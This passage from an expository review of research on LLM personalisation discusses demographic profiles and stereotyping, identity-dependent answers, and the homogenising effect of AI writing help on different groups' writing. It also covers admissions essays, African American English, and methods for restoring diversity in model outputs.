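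Fewer studies measure outcomes than preferences. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) reports a worldwide randomised experiment in which researchers received AI-generated criticism of their manuscripts. The criticism led to substantial revisions, and researchers in what the study calls "low-category groups" benefited more than others. A shared tool can therefore narrow a gap between groups. The experiment didn't compare uniform criticism with criticism adapted to each researcher, so it can't show whether adaptation would have helped more.

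None of these studies gave some people a uniform answer and similar people an adapted one, then measured which group fared better. Most of the argument that uniform answers are less useful is therefore inferred from what models write. The inference is safe when a Canadian receives US tax rules, because anyone can check the answer against Canadian law. It is much weaker for tone and viewpoint, where an answer that looks generic to a researcher may suit the user. A direct test would be fairly simple for legal questions. Researchers could randomly assign recent migrants to a model that guesses their country or one that asks for it, then check how many in each group end up with the right rule.

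## Does telling the model about a person make its answers fit that person better?

If a model's answers ignore the circumstances of the person asking, an obvious remedy is to describe that person in the prompt. A common way is for software to place a demographic profile, a short list of facts about the person, before their question. A profile might read "age 57, male, clerical job, working class, living in Europe, not an immigrant". Similar descriptions are used to create synthetic respondents, which answer in place of the person described, but here the aim is to give that person more useful answers.

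*Alignment by Stereotyping*, a September 2026 study by Qishuai Zhong and colleagues, tested whether profiles bring a model closer to the individual or only to the individual's group. The study used 1,000 World Values Survey respondents and 55 of the survey's questions, five from each of 11 subject areas. Seven models answered the questions under three conditions: with no information about the user, with a demographic profile, and with a conversation in which the user had asked a chatbot for advice about a career or investments. In the conversations, users mentioned their demographic details in passing. One, for example, wrote that he was 57 and had a clerical job in Serbia.

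### Accuracy and closeness to the group

The study's main measure of fit is value alignment accuracy, which is the correlation between the model's 55 answers for a person and that person's own answers, averaged over all 1,000 people. Much of this correlation arises because almost everyone ranks things in roughly the same order of importance, so a model can score well by giving the same sensible answers for everybody. GPT-5.1 scored 0.584 with no information about anyone.

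The homogenisation rate measures closeness to the group. A group's centroid, c, is the median answer to each question among people who share a characteristic, such as their level of education. The distance between a set of answers, a, and the centroid is

d(a, c) = √[(a₁ − c₁)² + (a₂ − c₂)² + ... + (a₅₅ − c₅₅)²]

The homogenisation rate is the share of people for whom the model's answers are closer to the centroid than the person's own answers are. The table gives the average over six characteristics. The conversation columns average the career and investment topics.

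| Model | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, conversation | Homogenisation, profile | Homogenisation, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
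| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

Profiles raised accuracy for five of the seven models, by 0.03 to 0.27. The models that were least accurate without a profile gained the most, and all five ended up between 0.605 and 0.617. Profiles seem to have helped weak models reach the level of good ones more than they helped good ones improve.

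When GPT-5.1 was given a person's profile, its answers were closer to the group's centroid than the person's own for 80.8% of people. Zhong and colleagues compare this with a human baseline of 50%, which is how often a randomly chosen member of the group is closer to the centroid than the person in question. The baseline is expected to be about 50%, because two people picked at random from the same group are equally likely to be the closer one.

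The researchers used a permutation test to check whether the models' closeness to the centroids was related to demographics. They shuffled the group labels 10,000 times for each model and characteristic, so that each "education group", for example, became a random mix of people, and recalculated the homogenisation rate each time. If the real rate is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. Five models had real rates above that threshold for all six characteristics.

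This shows that the five models used the profiles, but a model that personalised its answers well would pass the test too. The test also doesn't show how much of the 80.8% depends on demographics. Shuffled groups have medians close to those of the whole sample, so a model that gives typical answers to everyone could have a high rate even with shuffled labels.

### Stereotype or best guess?

Zhong and colleagues conclude that profiles improve accuracy by replacing individuals with group prototypes, an effect they call "alignment by stereotyping". But a good predictor given only a few facts about someone would also stay close to the group's typical answer.

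Suppose a group's answers to a question on a ten-point scale are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, each given by a fifth of its members. A model that knows only which group a person belongs to has to make one guess, g. Its average squared error is

average of (answer − g)² = variance + (mean − g)²

The group's answers have a mean of 5 and a variance of 4, so guessing 5 gives the lowest possible average squared error, which is 4. If the model instead copied a random member of the group, its answers would be as varied as the group's, but the average squared error would double to 8. The best guess is also closer to the median than four in five people's actual answers are, so the model's homogenisation rate on this question is 80% even though it could not have guessed better. Over 55 questions, the rate would be close to 100%, because hardly anyone gives the typical answer every time.

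Information about a person should change the guess about their answer, but often not by much. Suppose a group averages 5 on two related questions, with the same spread on both, and answers to the two correlate at 0.3 within the group. If a person answered 8 to one question, the best guess for the other is 5 + 0.3 × (8 − 5), or 5.9.

A rate above 50% is therefore weak evidence of stereotyping. Exaggerated differences between groups would be stronger evidence, since the best guesses in this example would reproduce those differences exactly. Zhong and colleagues found that, with profiles, the distances between groups were 46% too large in Qwen 2.5 72B and 77% too large in QwQ 32B, so both models caricatured the groups. In GPT-5.1 the distances were 5% too small, while the spread within groups was only 55% of the human figure. GPT-5.1 made members of each group too similar without exaggerating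 the differences between groups, much as a good predictor would.

The paper's best evidence against this reading is Qwen 2.5 7B, which had a homogenisation rate of 69.4% even though its accuracy fell when it received profiles. Its closeness to the centroid clearly didn't come from successful prediction. But it passed the permutation test for only three of the six characteristics, and a small model's failure to use profiles well is weak evidence about GPT-5.1.

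Other studies, however, suggest that the models weren't good predictors. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-4o to predict which statements 800 participants in the same survey had agreed with. GPT-4o was right 54.8% of the time with no information, 60.3% with demographics and 63.5% with 200 of the person's own statements. Adding demographics to the statements made no significant difference. Predicting the world's most common answer for everyone was right 65.0% of the time, which was better than GPT-4o did with the person's own statements.

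The statements contained much more information than GPT-4o extracted. When the researchers predicted a person's answer from the majority view among people with the most similar statements, they were right 73.7% of the time. This method needs survey data from tens of thousands of other people, which a chatbot doesn't usually have, but it shows that knowing someone's opinions can help a great deal. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, language models also gave lower probabilities to people's true answers than simple demographic baselines did, so the models' poor performance isn't just a result of having to commit to one answer.

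How much a profile can help depends on the question. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) found that facts about a person explained only 1.4% to 10.6% of the variance in how people labelled texts, depending on the dataset, but more than 70% in responses to a US election survey. For most judgements about a text, even a model that used the profile perfectly could predict very little of how individuals differ.

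### Does a conversation reveal more?

Conversations reduced the homogenisation rate for all seven models, and for GPT-5.1 it fell from 80.8% to 32.4%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a short demographic label evokes a group stereotype, while a conversation supplies details about the individual that override it. They recommend that chatbots remember past interactions instead of demographic labels.

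But the conversations can't have revealed what these people really thought, because GPT-5 wrote the user's side from the same demographic profile and invented any further personal details. Using those details could make answers less typical of the group, but there was no particular reason for it to bring them closer to the real person's answers. Most models were less accurate with the conversations than with a profile. For four of the seven, including GPT-5.1, the answers were more distinctive but less accurate than with no information at all.

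The instructions also differed. The profile prompt described the model as a chatbot that gives personalised responses, while the conversation prompt asked it to adopt the user's perspective and began the question with "Assume you are me". This difference probably doesn't explain the result for GPT-5.1, because its homogenisation rate was still 85% after one turn of a career conversation and 81% after three, and fell to 24% only with all five. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell more gradually, and Qwen 2.5 72B's hardly fell at all. Most of the demographic words came in the first turn, so the later turns mainly added other material.

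The researchers repeated the comparison with 80 real conversations, and three of four models again moved further from the group centroids. This makes it less likely that the effect comes from GPT-5's writing. However, they measured only the distance from the centroids, not whether the answers suited the participants.

In another small test, Zhong and colleagues added some of the person's real survey opinions to the profile, as a chatbot's memory might. GPT-5.1's homogenisation rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. They see this as a warning that memories can strengthen stereotypes. They may be right, but they don't report accuracy for this test, and adding the person's real opinions could have made the predictions more accurate. A fair comparison of profiles and conversations would use real conversations with people who had also answered the survey, and would report accuracy for both.

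### Models that judge on a group's behalf

Companies and researchers also use models as judges, for instance to rate whether a comment is offensive. People disagree about such judgements, so a developer may add a profile to get a particular group's view. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 open models and human ratings of 7,210 texts. The raters had used five-point scales to judge how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite work emails were and how intimate tweets were.

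The researchers read each model's probabilities for the five ratings and compared them with the ratings a group gave. Their score is 1 minus the normalised Wasserstein distance, which Czolgowski and Iyasele also used, so 1 is a perfect match.

Without a profile, the models matched White and college-educated raters best, and matched men and women about equally. Each text had only about six raters, with fewer from minority groups, which can make those groups' ratings look more erratic and harder to match. When Occhipinti and colleagues equalised the number of raters across groups, the gaps shrank, but the groups stayed in the same order for the instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests.

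Adding a profile barely changed those models' average score, but it moved them slightly closer to White raters and men, and further from Black raters, Asian raters and women. The losses were mostly in offensiveness ratings. When a model received the profile of a Black woman, its score against Black women's ratings fell by 0.087, equivalent to moving about a third of its probability one step further from their ratings on the scale.

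Black raters rated comments 0.052 higher than the average rater on a scale from 0 to 1, but the profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. This overshoot can't fully explain the loss, because a model that started at the overall human average would still have ended up closer to Black raters. The tuned models' ratings were probably too high already. Women rated comments only 0.003 above average, but the profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

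The study comes close to a direct test, which earlier comparisons of tuned and untuned models lacked. It tests 11 models before and after instruction-tuning, using the same profiles, and compares the results with real ratings. The table shows the average rating from Black raters minus the average from White raters, and the corresponding difference between the two profiles' effects on the models.

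| Task | People | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Intimacy | 0.043 | 0.019 | 0.047 |
| Politeness | 0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |

On offensiveness, the untuned models reproduced the racial difference almost exactly, and the tuned models exaggerated it by half. This supports the paper's suggestion that instruction-tuning causes the problem. But the tuned models were more accurate on intimacy, and both kinds got the direction of the difference wrong on politeness, so tuning doesn't always exaggerate group differences.

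The politeness results also show that a profile can help for the wrong reason. The models rated emails as much less polite than people did, and almost any profile raised their ratings. This brought the models' ratings closer to those of most groups, even though only 5 of the 11 profiles shifted the ratings in the same direction as the group's actual difference from the average.

### The case for giving everyone the same answer

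The answers to many questions should not depend on who is asking. If a model changes its answer about whether a medical claim is true based on the user's religion, it gives some users a wrong answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, tested three open models with questions like this. They added a sentence stating one of 18 identities, such as "I am Muslim" or "I am unemployed", to each question. They then measured factual accuracy, performance on difficult exam questions, handling of ambiguous questions and refusal of harmful requests.

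All four varied with the stated identity. On a test of common misconceptions, the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B differed by up to 3.8 percentage points between identities. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could tell true answers from false ones about equally well for every identity, which suggests that the model had the same knowledge available but used it less consistently in its replies.

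Their remedy is to hide the user's identity when it doesn't matter. A program finds the demographic terms in a question, and a language model deletes those whose removal wouldn't change the information needed for the answer. The main model then answers the edited question. In their example, a user mentions being in high school, then asks what the sign of the covenant is for Jewish males. The edited question leaves out the user's schooling but keeps "Jewish".

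Zhang and colleagues measured the remaining inequality as the average distance between each identity's score and the mean score for all identities. Hiding irrelevant identities reduced this inequality by 77% on the misconceptions test, 89% on the exam questions, 73% on ambiguous questions and 57% on harmful requests. Accuracy stayed about the same as when the prompts mentioned no identity. Telling the model to ignore the user's identity was less reliable and made refusals of harmful requests less equal.

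The reductions are unsurprising, because 18 questions that differ only in the user's identity become identical once that identity is removed. The original differences were also mostly small. The average distance from the mean was below one percentage point in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test, although it was 4.5 points for one model on the exam questions. Some of the differences may come from adding any extra sentence, since adding "I was born in 1985" changed Llama's accuracy by about 2 points.

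Information about a user can change a model's advice in ways that matter to them. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) found that models suggested salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users when the prompt stated their age. The models also more often advised non-binary users than other users to seek medical attention. The seven models tested are now old, but *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* found that GPT-5.2's legal advice also varied with cues about the user's race. Whether Black or White users received more favourable answers depended on which cue was used.

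Tests in which users state their identity probably overstate the differences between groups in ordinary use, because most people don't mention their race when they ask about, say, a contract. Weeber and colleagues found significant differences between groups in 20 of 24 comparisons when users stated their identity, in 9 when the model saw a real person's past conversations, and in 1 when the system prompt contained only a name.

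Users also can't easily detect unequal treatment, since each person sees only their own answer. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) found that chatbots gave racially stereotypical recommendations whether people revealed their race deliberately or by accident. Nothing in the replies indicated that race had influenced them, so someone who disliked the recommendations wouldn't have known what to correct.

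### When equal treatment and fit conflict

Treating people equally sometimes means giving them different answers. The US military draft has applied to men but not women, so a man and a woman who ask about it need different answers. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which called for distinguishing between groups. GPT-4o scored at least 0.97 out of 1 on two popular fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new questions. Telling the models to be unbiased usually made them worse at recognising real differences. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but denied it when told to be fair.

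Some of the questions have no neutral answer. One is whether there should be a greater effort to increase the number of Black management analysts, with "yes" scored as correct. A low score on such questions may reflect disagreement about affirmative action rather than ignorance of group differences. The legal and factual questions don't have this problem.

Models may do better if they decide whether group differences are relevant before they answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, first decide whether a question justified treating groups differently and then answer it. This gave the best results of five methods in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. However, the score covers only questions where the researchers thought groups should be distinguished, so a model could raise it by distinguishing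 them everywhere. Wang and Phan's team had earlier found that prompts encouraging models to notice differences also led them to distinguish groups where they shouldn't.

A model can treat people equally and still fit its answers to them if identity affects the answer only where the facts require it. It can also adapt the style without changing the content. Zhang and Chen's team had a model rewrite its answers for a high school student or someone with a PhD, then check that the meaning was the same. If it wasn't, the user received the original answer. The high school and PhD versions differed considerably in reading level but were nearly equal in accuracy.

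The conflict arises when a group label predicts what someone wants, but only imperfectly. Suppose 60% of older users prefer detailed replies, 60% of younger users prefer short ones, and the two groups are the same size. One style for everybody suits half the users. Choosing by age suits 60%, but because of their age, the other 40% of each group get a style they don't want. This is probably a good trade for reply length, since anyone can ask for a different length, but it is a bad one for salary advice. If women in a job earn less on average, suggesting a lower salary to a woman might predict her pay more accurately, but it could also lead her to ask for less than she would have got.

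In medical questions, however, the user's identity can matter. Weeber and colleagues note that extreme tiredness and nausea can be symptoms of a heart attack in many women, so deleting "I am a woman" from a question about them could be dangerous. The filter that hides identities is instructed to keep any term whose relevance is uncertain. In a check of 500 edited questions, two of the researchers agreed with its decisions 98.8% of the time, but those questions came from the misconceptions test, where the user's identity rarely matters. Testing the filter on questions about symptoms would give much better evidence of whether it is safe.

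## Does writing with a model make people from different groups sound alike?

When people write with a model, its usual phrasing can end up in their text. An autocomplete tool suggests the next few words before the writer has chosen any, and accepting them takes one keystroke. A rewriting tool replaces some of the wording in a finished draft. Even small changes to each text can make many texts more alike. If a million people ask their bosses for leave and the same tool offers each of them "I hope this email finds you well", many of their emails will open the same way, wherever the writers come from.

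### Indian and American writers

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports a controlled experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had lived in their own country all their lives. Each wrote at least 50 words in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, plus an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned participants to write alone or with suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which appeared whenever the writer paused. The prompt included the subject but not the writer's country. The first food GPT-4o suggested to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

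The average cosine similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same subject was 0.48 without the model's suggestions and 0.54 with them. Essays also became more alike within each country, so part of the increase reflects a general rise in similarity. The suggestions brought Indian essays 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American ones, and American essays 0.12 standard deviations closer to unaided Indian ones. This modest tilt towards American writing may be partly because the Indians took 53% of their text from suggestions, while the Americans took 42%.

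A classifier trained on the unaided essays identified the writer's country 90.6% of the time, compared with 83.5% for one trained on the assisted essays. For the emails, which contain no dishes or festivals that would reveal the writer's country, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Guessing "Indian" every time would have been right for 55% of the assisted emails, so they contained almost nothing the classifier could use to tell the groups apart. There were only 65 of those emails, so the exact figure is uncertain. Better grammar doesn't explain the change, because errors fell by similar amounts in both groups.

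The suggestions also made some descriptions more generic. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while an essay written with suggestions described family gatherings and a time of happiness and warmth. There is little evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Three of the 36 Indians with suggestions named sushi as their favourite food, and none of the 24 without did. But if the suggestions had no effect, all three would still be in the larger group by chance about one time in five.

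Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that the tool raised Americans' productivity more. But Indians finished a task 35% faster with suggestions and Americans 30% faster, and the difference in time saved was not significant. Americans gain more only when the researchers divide writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted. Because they divide the whole speed rather than the increase in speed, the Indians, who accepted more suggestions and wrote more slowly without help, would score lower even if each suggestion saved them as much time as it saved the Americans.

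The claim that Indians had to edit suggestions more often is weak too. They did so in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans. The researchers tested this gap on 100 random resamples of the same data, which can make almost any gap significant if there are enough resamples.

### What a rewrite removes

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, studied more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. In one experiment, they had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT, using neutral instructions such as "Rephrase the following text". They then scored each text's complexity by averaging five measures, such as vocabulary variety and the distance between grammatically linked words.

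They report that rewriting usually reduced the variance of this score, by 21% to 50%, but that the variance rose by 23% when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts. The rewrites mostly kept the original content. The similarity between original and rewrite was above 0.95 in 87% of cases, and four of the researchers who compared 20 pairs found almost no differences in information.

The next experiment tested whether a rewrite hides the author's traits. Sourati and colleagues used speeches from the US Congress, students' essays, reactions to news articles and Facebook posts, whose authors' traits were known from records or questionnaires. They trained classifiers to predict those traits from the original texts, then applied the same classifiers to the rewrites. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how often a predicted label is right with how many of the true cases the classifier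 finds. The last column gives the drop in score after rewriting, as a share of how far the original score was above chance.

| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Chance | Lead over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
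| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The classifiers were not much better than chance to begin with, so the average drop of about 6 points is large in relative terms. Rewriting removed between a third and a half of what they could detect about most traits, and nearly all of it for age.

These figures probably overstate how much information disappeared. The classifiers were trained on unpolished text, so they may have failed on the rewrites because the style was unfamiliar, even where clues about the writer remained. A classifier trained on rewrites might detect some of those clues. Agarwal and colleagues did train a new classifier on assisted essays, and it still did worse, so at least some of the loss in their experiment was real.

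The classifiers' errors also leaned in one direction, with rewritten texts more often labelled as the work of older people, men, Democrats and people with less empathy. This may mean the models write like such people, but a classifier can also default to one label when it is given unfamiliar text. The results for age, gender and party come from speeches that go back to the 1870s, so they are a poor guide to how today's users would come across.

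Finally, the researchers checked links between particular words and traits that psychologists use. Some clearly weakened. Women in Congress used more negative emotion words than men, by 0.25 standard deviations in the original speeches but only 0.09 in the rewrites. Other links that the paper counts as lost hardly changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns went from 0.064 to 0.055, which meant it was no longer statistically significant. The strongest links remained, such as the one between neuroticism and negative emotion words (0.190 before and 0.199 after).

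### Admission essays

Admissions essays for American universities are a useful test because applicants from very different backgrounds answer the same questions and are supposed to sound like themselves. Essays that a model writes from scratch tend to resemble those of privileged applicants. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025), a classifier trained on real essays labelled 74% to 90% of generated ones, depending on the model, as coming from applicants whose parents had attended college. Another labelled 60% to 95% as coming from private school applicants. The second result is less likely to come from the classifier defaulting to the most common group, because 85% of the real applicants had attended public schools.

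*Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* (2025) compared essays generated with and without telling the model an applicant's demographic details. It found the details "remarkably ineffective" at making the language resemble that of real applicants from the same group.

Most applicants probably don't submit a generated essay unchanged, so evidence from real applications matters more. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, compared 372,793 applicants' personal statements from before and after ChatGPT's release. Words became more varied and ideas less varied, both within and between essays. The trend was strongest among minority applicants. In their controlled experiments, AI use produced the same pattern. The Greek newspaper To Vima reports that students in these experiments had a model either revise an essay they had written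 before 2022 or write a new one, and that the revised essays stayed more distinct.

This result complicates the Congress and Reddit findings, which concern style. An applicant's vocabulary could become richer, and so look more individual, while their story becomes more like everyone else's.

### "Correcting" African American English

More than 30 million people speak African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested how six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters treat it. The researchers took 17,479 tweets from accounts that earlier work had identified as African American, had Gemini 3 Flash translate each into standard American English, and split the tweets into a beginning and a continuation. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room"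 to "Imma stay in my room".

All six models gave standard continuations a higher probability, even after a beginning in African American English. That alone is weak evidence of bias, since informal spellings are rarer in any large collection of text. When asked to choose between the two continuations, Phi-4 chose the standard version 60% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 was close to 50%, and Gemma 3 chose the African American version 63% of the time. But in a later test on 2,000 of the tweets, Gemma 3 chose the African American version only 43% of the time. That difference is too large to be chance, so the result evidently depends on details of the test.

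The title also goes further than this evidence supports. The researchers measured which continuation a model favours, and a model with such a preference might still leave a user's own sentences alone when asked to fix a typo. But the preference would directly affect what a tool suggests when it finishes people's sentences.

Their remedy, called activation steering, changes the model's internal activity while it writes. Each layer of a model computes a list of numbers, h, for every token. The researchers ran 7,000 pairs of texts through the model and averaged the difference between the two versions:

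v = average of [h(African American English) − h(standard English)]

After scaling v to a length of 1, they added it back whenever the model produced text:

new h = h + β × w × v

Here β sets the overall strength and w is the weight of the layer. To choose the layers, they scrambled the model's input at the words typical of African American English, then restored one layer at a time to see which best recovered the preference for a matching continuation. They steered only the four layers with the largest effect.

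Steering raised the share of matching choices after African American English by 18 to 24 percentage points, to between 50% and 66%. After standard English, the share stayed within 3 points of its original level. Three native speakers compared steered and original continuations of 200 tweets without knowing which was which. They judged the steered one a better match 73% of the time and the original 10% of the time. They also called 5% of the steered continuations exaggerated, against 35% of the originals, which matters because Black Americans have criticised models' imitations for overdoing the dialect. The judges belonged to the research team, so an independent panel should repeat this test.

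Steering does little harm in other respects, though Phi-3 became noticeably worse at predicting standard English. Its main limitation is that it requires access to a model's internal numbers. Users of commercial chatbots don't have that access, so the developer would have to offer steering as a setting.

### Who gains from standard prose?

A second-language writer may get a fairer reading if the text doesn't reveal their first language. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), GPT-4o graded students' essays and guessed their first-language background. When it made a guess, it was right 75% to 87% of the time. On some sets of essays, its grading errors for non-native writers were larger when it had recognised them as non-native. Polishing an essay with a model might prevent that recognition, but the study didn't test this,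 and some bias remained even when the guess was wrong.

Models can also give poorer students the kind of help that richer students already pay for. Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* that models may give feedback to students who have little access to traditional writing support. Times Higher Education's *Low-income students more likely to submit AI admissions essays* (2026) reports that poorer applicants to one selective college used models more often than richer applicants did.

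The best evidence on whether AI writing help benefits applicants is discouraging. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. The programme banned AI, but by 2025 a commercial detector flagged at least one essay as mainly AI-written for 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. Essay quality rose after ChatGPT's release, mainly in grammar, style and clarity, and it rose most for international applicants.

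In 2023 and 2024, the typical applicant with AI-written essays was about 3.5 percentage points less likely to get in than a comparable applicant without them. That figure includes any advantage from better prose. Among applicants with essays of equal quality, the gap was about 6 points. Applicants who broke the rules by using AI may differ from others in ways the data don't capture, so AI use may not have caused the whole gap.

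An experiment with five admissions officers supports the idea of a penalty for essays that seem AI-written. Given one AI-written and one human essay, the officers would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI about 70% of the time. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after Isley and colleagues adjusted for quality and for whether a model had written them. A human writer whose style resembles a model's could therefore be penalised too. The penalty might be different in a programme that allowed AI.

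Readers also lose information about the writer. An essay or cover letter helps an employer judge applicants partly because good ones are hard to write. In experiments on hiring and business pitches, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* found that when candidates could use AI for their text, evaluators wanted 6% to 9% more of other, costlier evidence, such as background checks. AI helped weaker candidates slightly more than strong ones, which made the two harder to tell apart. Employers who turn to background checks might also rely more on schools and contacts, and the applicants with the most to gain from polished prose often have fewer of these advantages.

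The harm to medicine is more speculative. Sourati and colleagues note in their review that people at risk of Alzheimer's disease may drop small grammatical words, repeat themselves and misspell more. A tool that tidies their emails would hide these signs. Clinics can ask patients to speak or write without help, so this would mainly hinder attempts to spot illness in everyday text. Many people would welcome that, because insurers can detect illness from the same signs. The review accepts that hiding them protects against surveillance and discrimination.

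Researchers who infer personality or politics from online text can no longer assume that the words are the author's own.

### Will people push back?

Perhaps sameness corrects itself. If everybody's essay is fluent, fluency stops impressing anyone, and writers have a reason to sound different. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, work through these incentives mathematically. Each writer i has a preferred style, rᵢ, which is a list of how often they use various features of language. The model's style is q, and λ measures the pressure to conform, from 0 to 1. With repeated use, the writer's style settles at

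(1 − λ) × rᵢ + λ × q

Suppose one person would naturally use a dialect form in 10% of sentences and another in 50%, while the model uses it in 20%. If λ, the weight given to the model's rate, is 0.5, they end up at 15% and 35%. The gap has halved, and it disappears only if λ is 1.

When writers choose λ for themselves, those who value a distinctive style conform less, as the objection predicts. But they may still conform more than is best for everyone, because each writer weighs the clarity they gain against the voice they lose and ignores how variety benefits other people. Thejaswi and colleagues tested this only in simulations, so their results show only that writers' resistance may be too weak.

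Human readers give applicants conflicting incentives. The admissions officers who marked down suspected AI prose gave applicants a reason to avoid it. But in Moon and colleagues' study, raters found the essays written after ChatGPT's release more creative because of their varied vocabulary, even when they considered many essays together. Applicants who write to please such raters would have little reason to look for more unusual ideas.

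It is also unclear whether people's own writing has changed. Agarwal and colleagues measured essays written with the suggestions on screen, and didn't ask the same people to write without them afterwards. In the rewriting experiments, authors couldn't reject changes.

Sourati and colleagues tracked Reddit stories, local news articles and paper abstracts from 2018 to 2023 or 2024. After ChatGPT's release, the variance in complexity trended downwards in all three. It had already been falling for years among the abstracts, though more slowly, and had been rising slightly among the news articles. A rise in AI-written text predicted later falls in variance for the stories and abstracts but not for the news. The result for the stories is fragile because the test fitted 41 coefficients to 62 months of data.

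Even a solid trend like this would not show that people have changed how they write. If a fifth of the stories on a site come from a model, the collection becomes more uniform even if everyone else writes as before. The same is true of the admission essays. To detect a lasting change, researchers would need to collect unaided writing from the same people before and after months of using a model, and compare it with writing by people who had not used one.

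## What restores variety, and at what cost?

Making a model's answers more varied is easy, because random answers are very varied. Restoring the variation that real people have is much harder.

Suppose two groups of equal size answer a five-point question. In group A, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% choose options 1 to 5 respectively, and in group B these percentages are reversed. Overall, a fifth of people choose each option. The groups average 3.5 and 2.5, and the total variance is 2, of which 0.25 lies between the groups. A program that picks a number from 1 to 5 at random also has a variance of 2 and matches the overall share of each answer. But both simulated groups average 3, and knowing a person's group doesn't help predict their simulated answer.

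A slightly better program draws its answers from group A's percentages for members of group A and from group B's for members of group B. It reproduces both the gap between the groups and the spread within them, so it would pass many of the tests in earlier studies, but a good remedy has to do better. The program still draws each answer independently, so someone who wants stricter gun laws on one question is no more likely than the rest of their group to want them on the next, and may say the opposite a week later.

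### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalised sampling changes the request without changing the model. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, rather than for one joke, then uses them all or picks one at random. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues argue that a tuned model gives the most typical reply to whatever it receives, which is a stock joke when the request is for one joke and a range of jokes when the request is for a distribution.

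In creative writing, the method made replies 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. Tulu 3's diversity score on poems rose from 10.8% to about 30%, which is two-thirds of the base model's score. Quality fell more in smaller models, such as GPT-4.1 mini, than in larger ones. The extra replies also cost more to generate, which is wasteful if the user needs only one.

Much of the gain in variety may come from asking for a list. People rated how much pairs of jokes differed on a scale from 1 to 4. Jokes from separate requests scored 1.83, those from a plain list 2.93 and those from a list with probabilities 3.01. The probabilities helped more with poems, where the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from adding probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers, adding them to a plain request lowered GPT-4o's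 coverage of the possible answers from 93% to 87%, but raised a small Llama model's from 92% to 94%.

These experiments measured general variety, as did the tests of prompts that specify what should differ. Zhang and colleagues came closer to simulating a population when they had models play people being persuaded to give to charity. With verbalised sampling, GPT-4.1 matched the real donations about as well as a small model trained on the real conversations, but the comparison did not look at groups separately. Another version of the method asks only for replies with probabilities below 10%. This adds variety by leaving out answers that the model rates as common, so it would represent public opinion badly.

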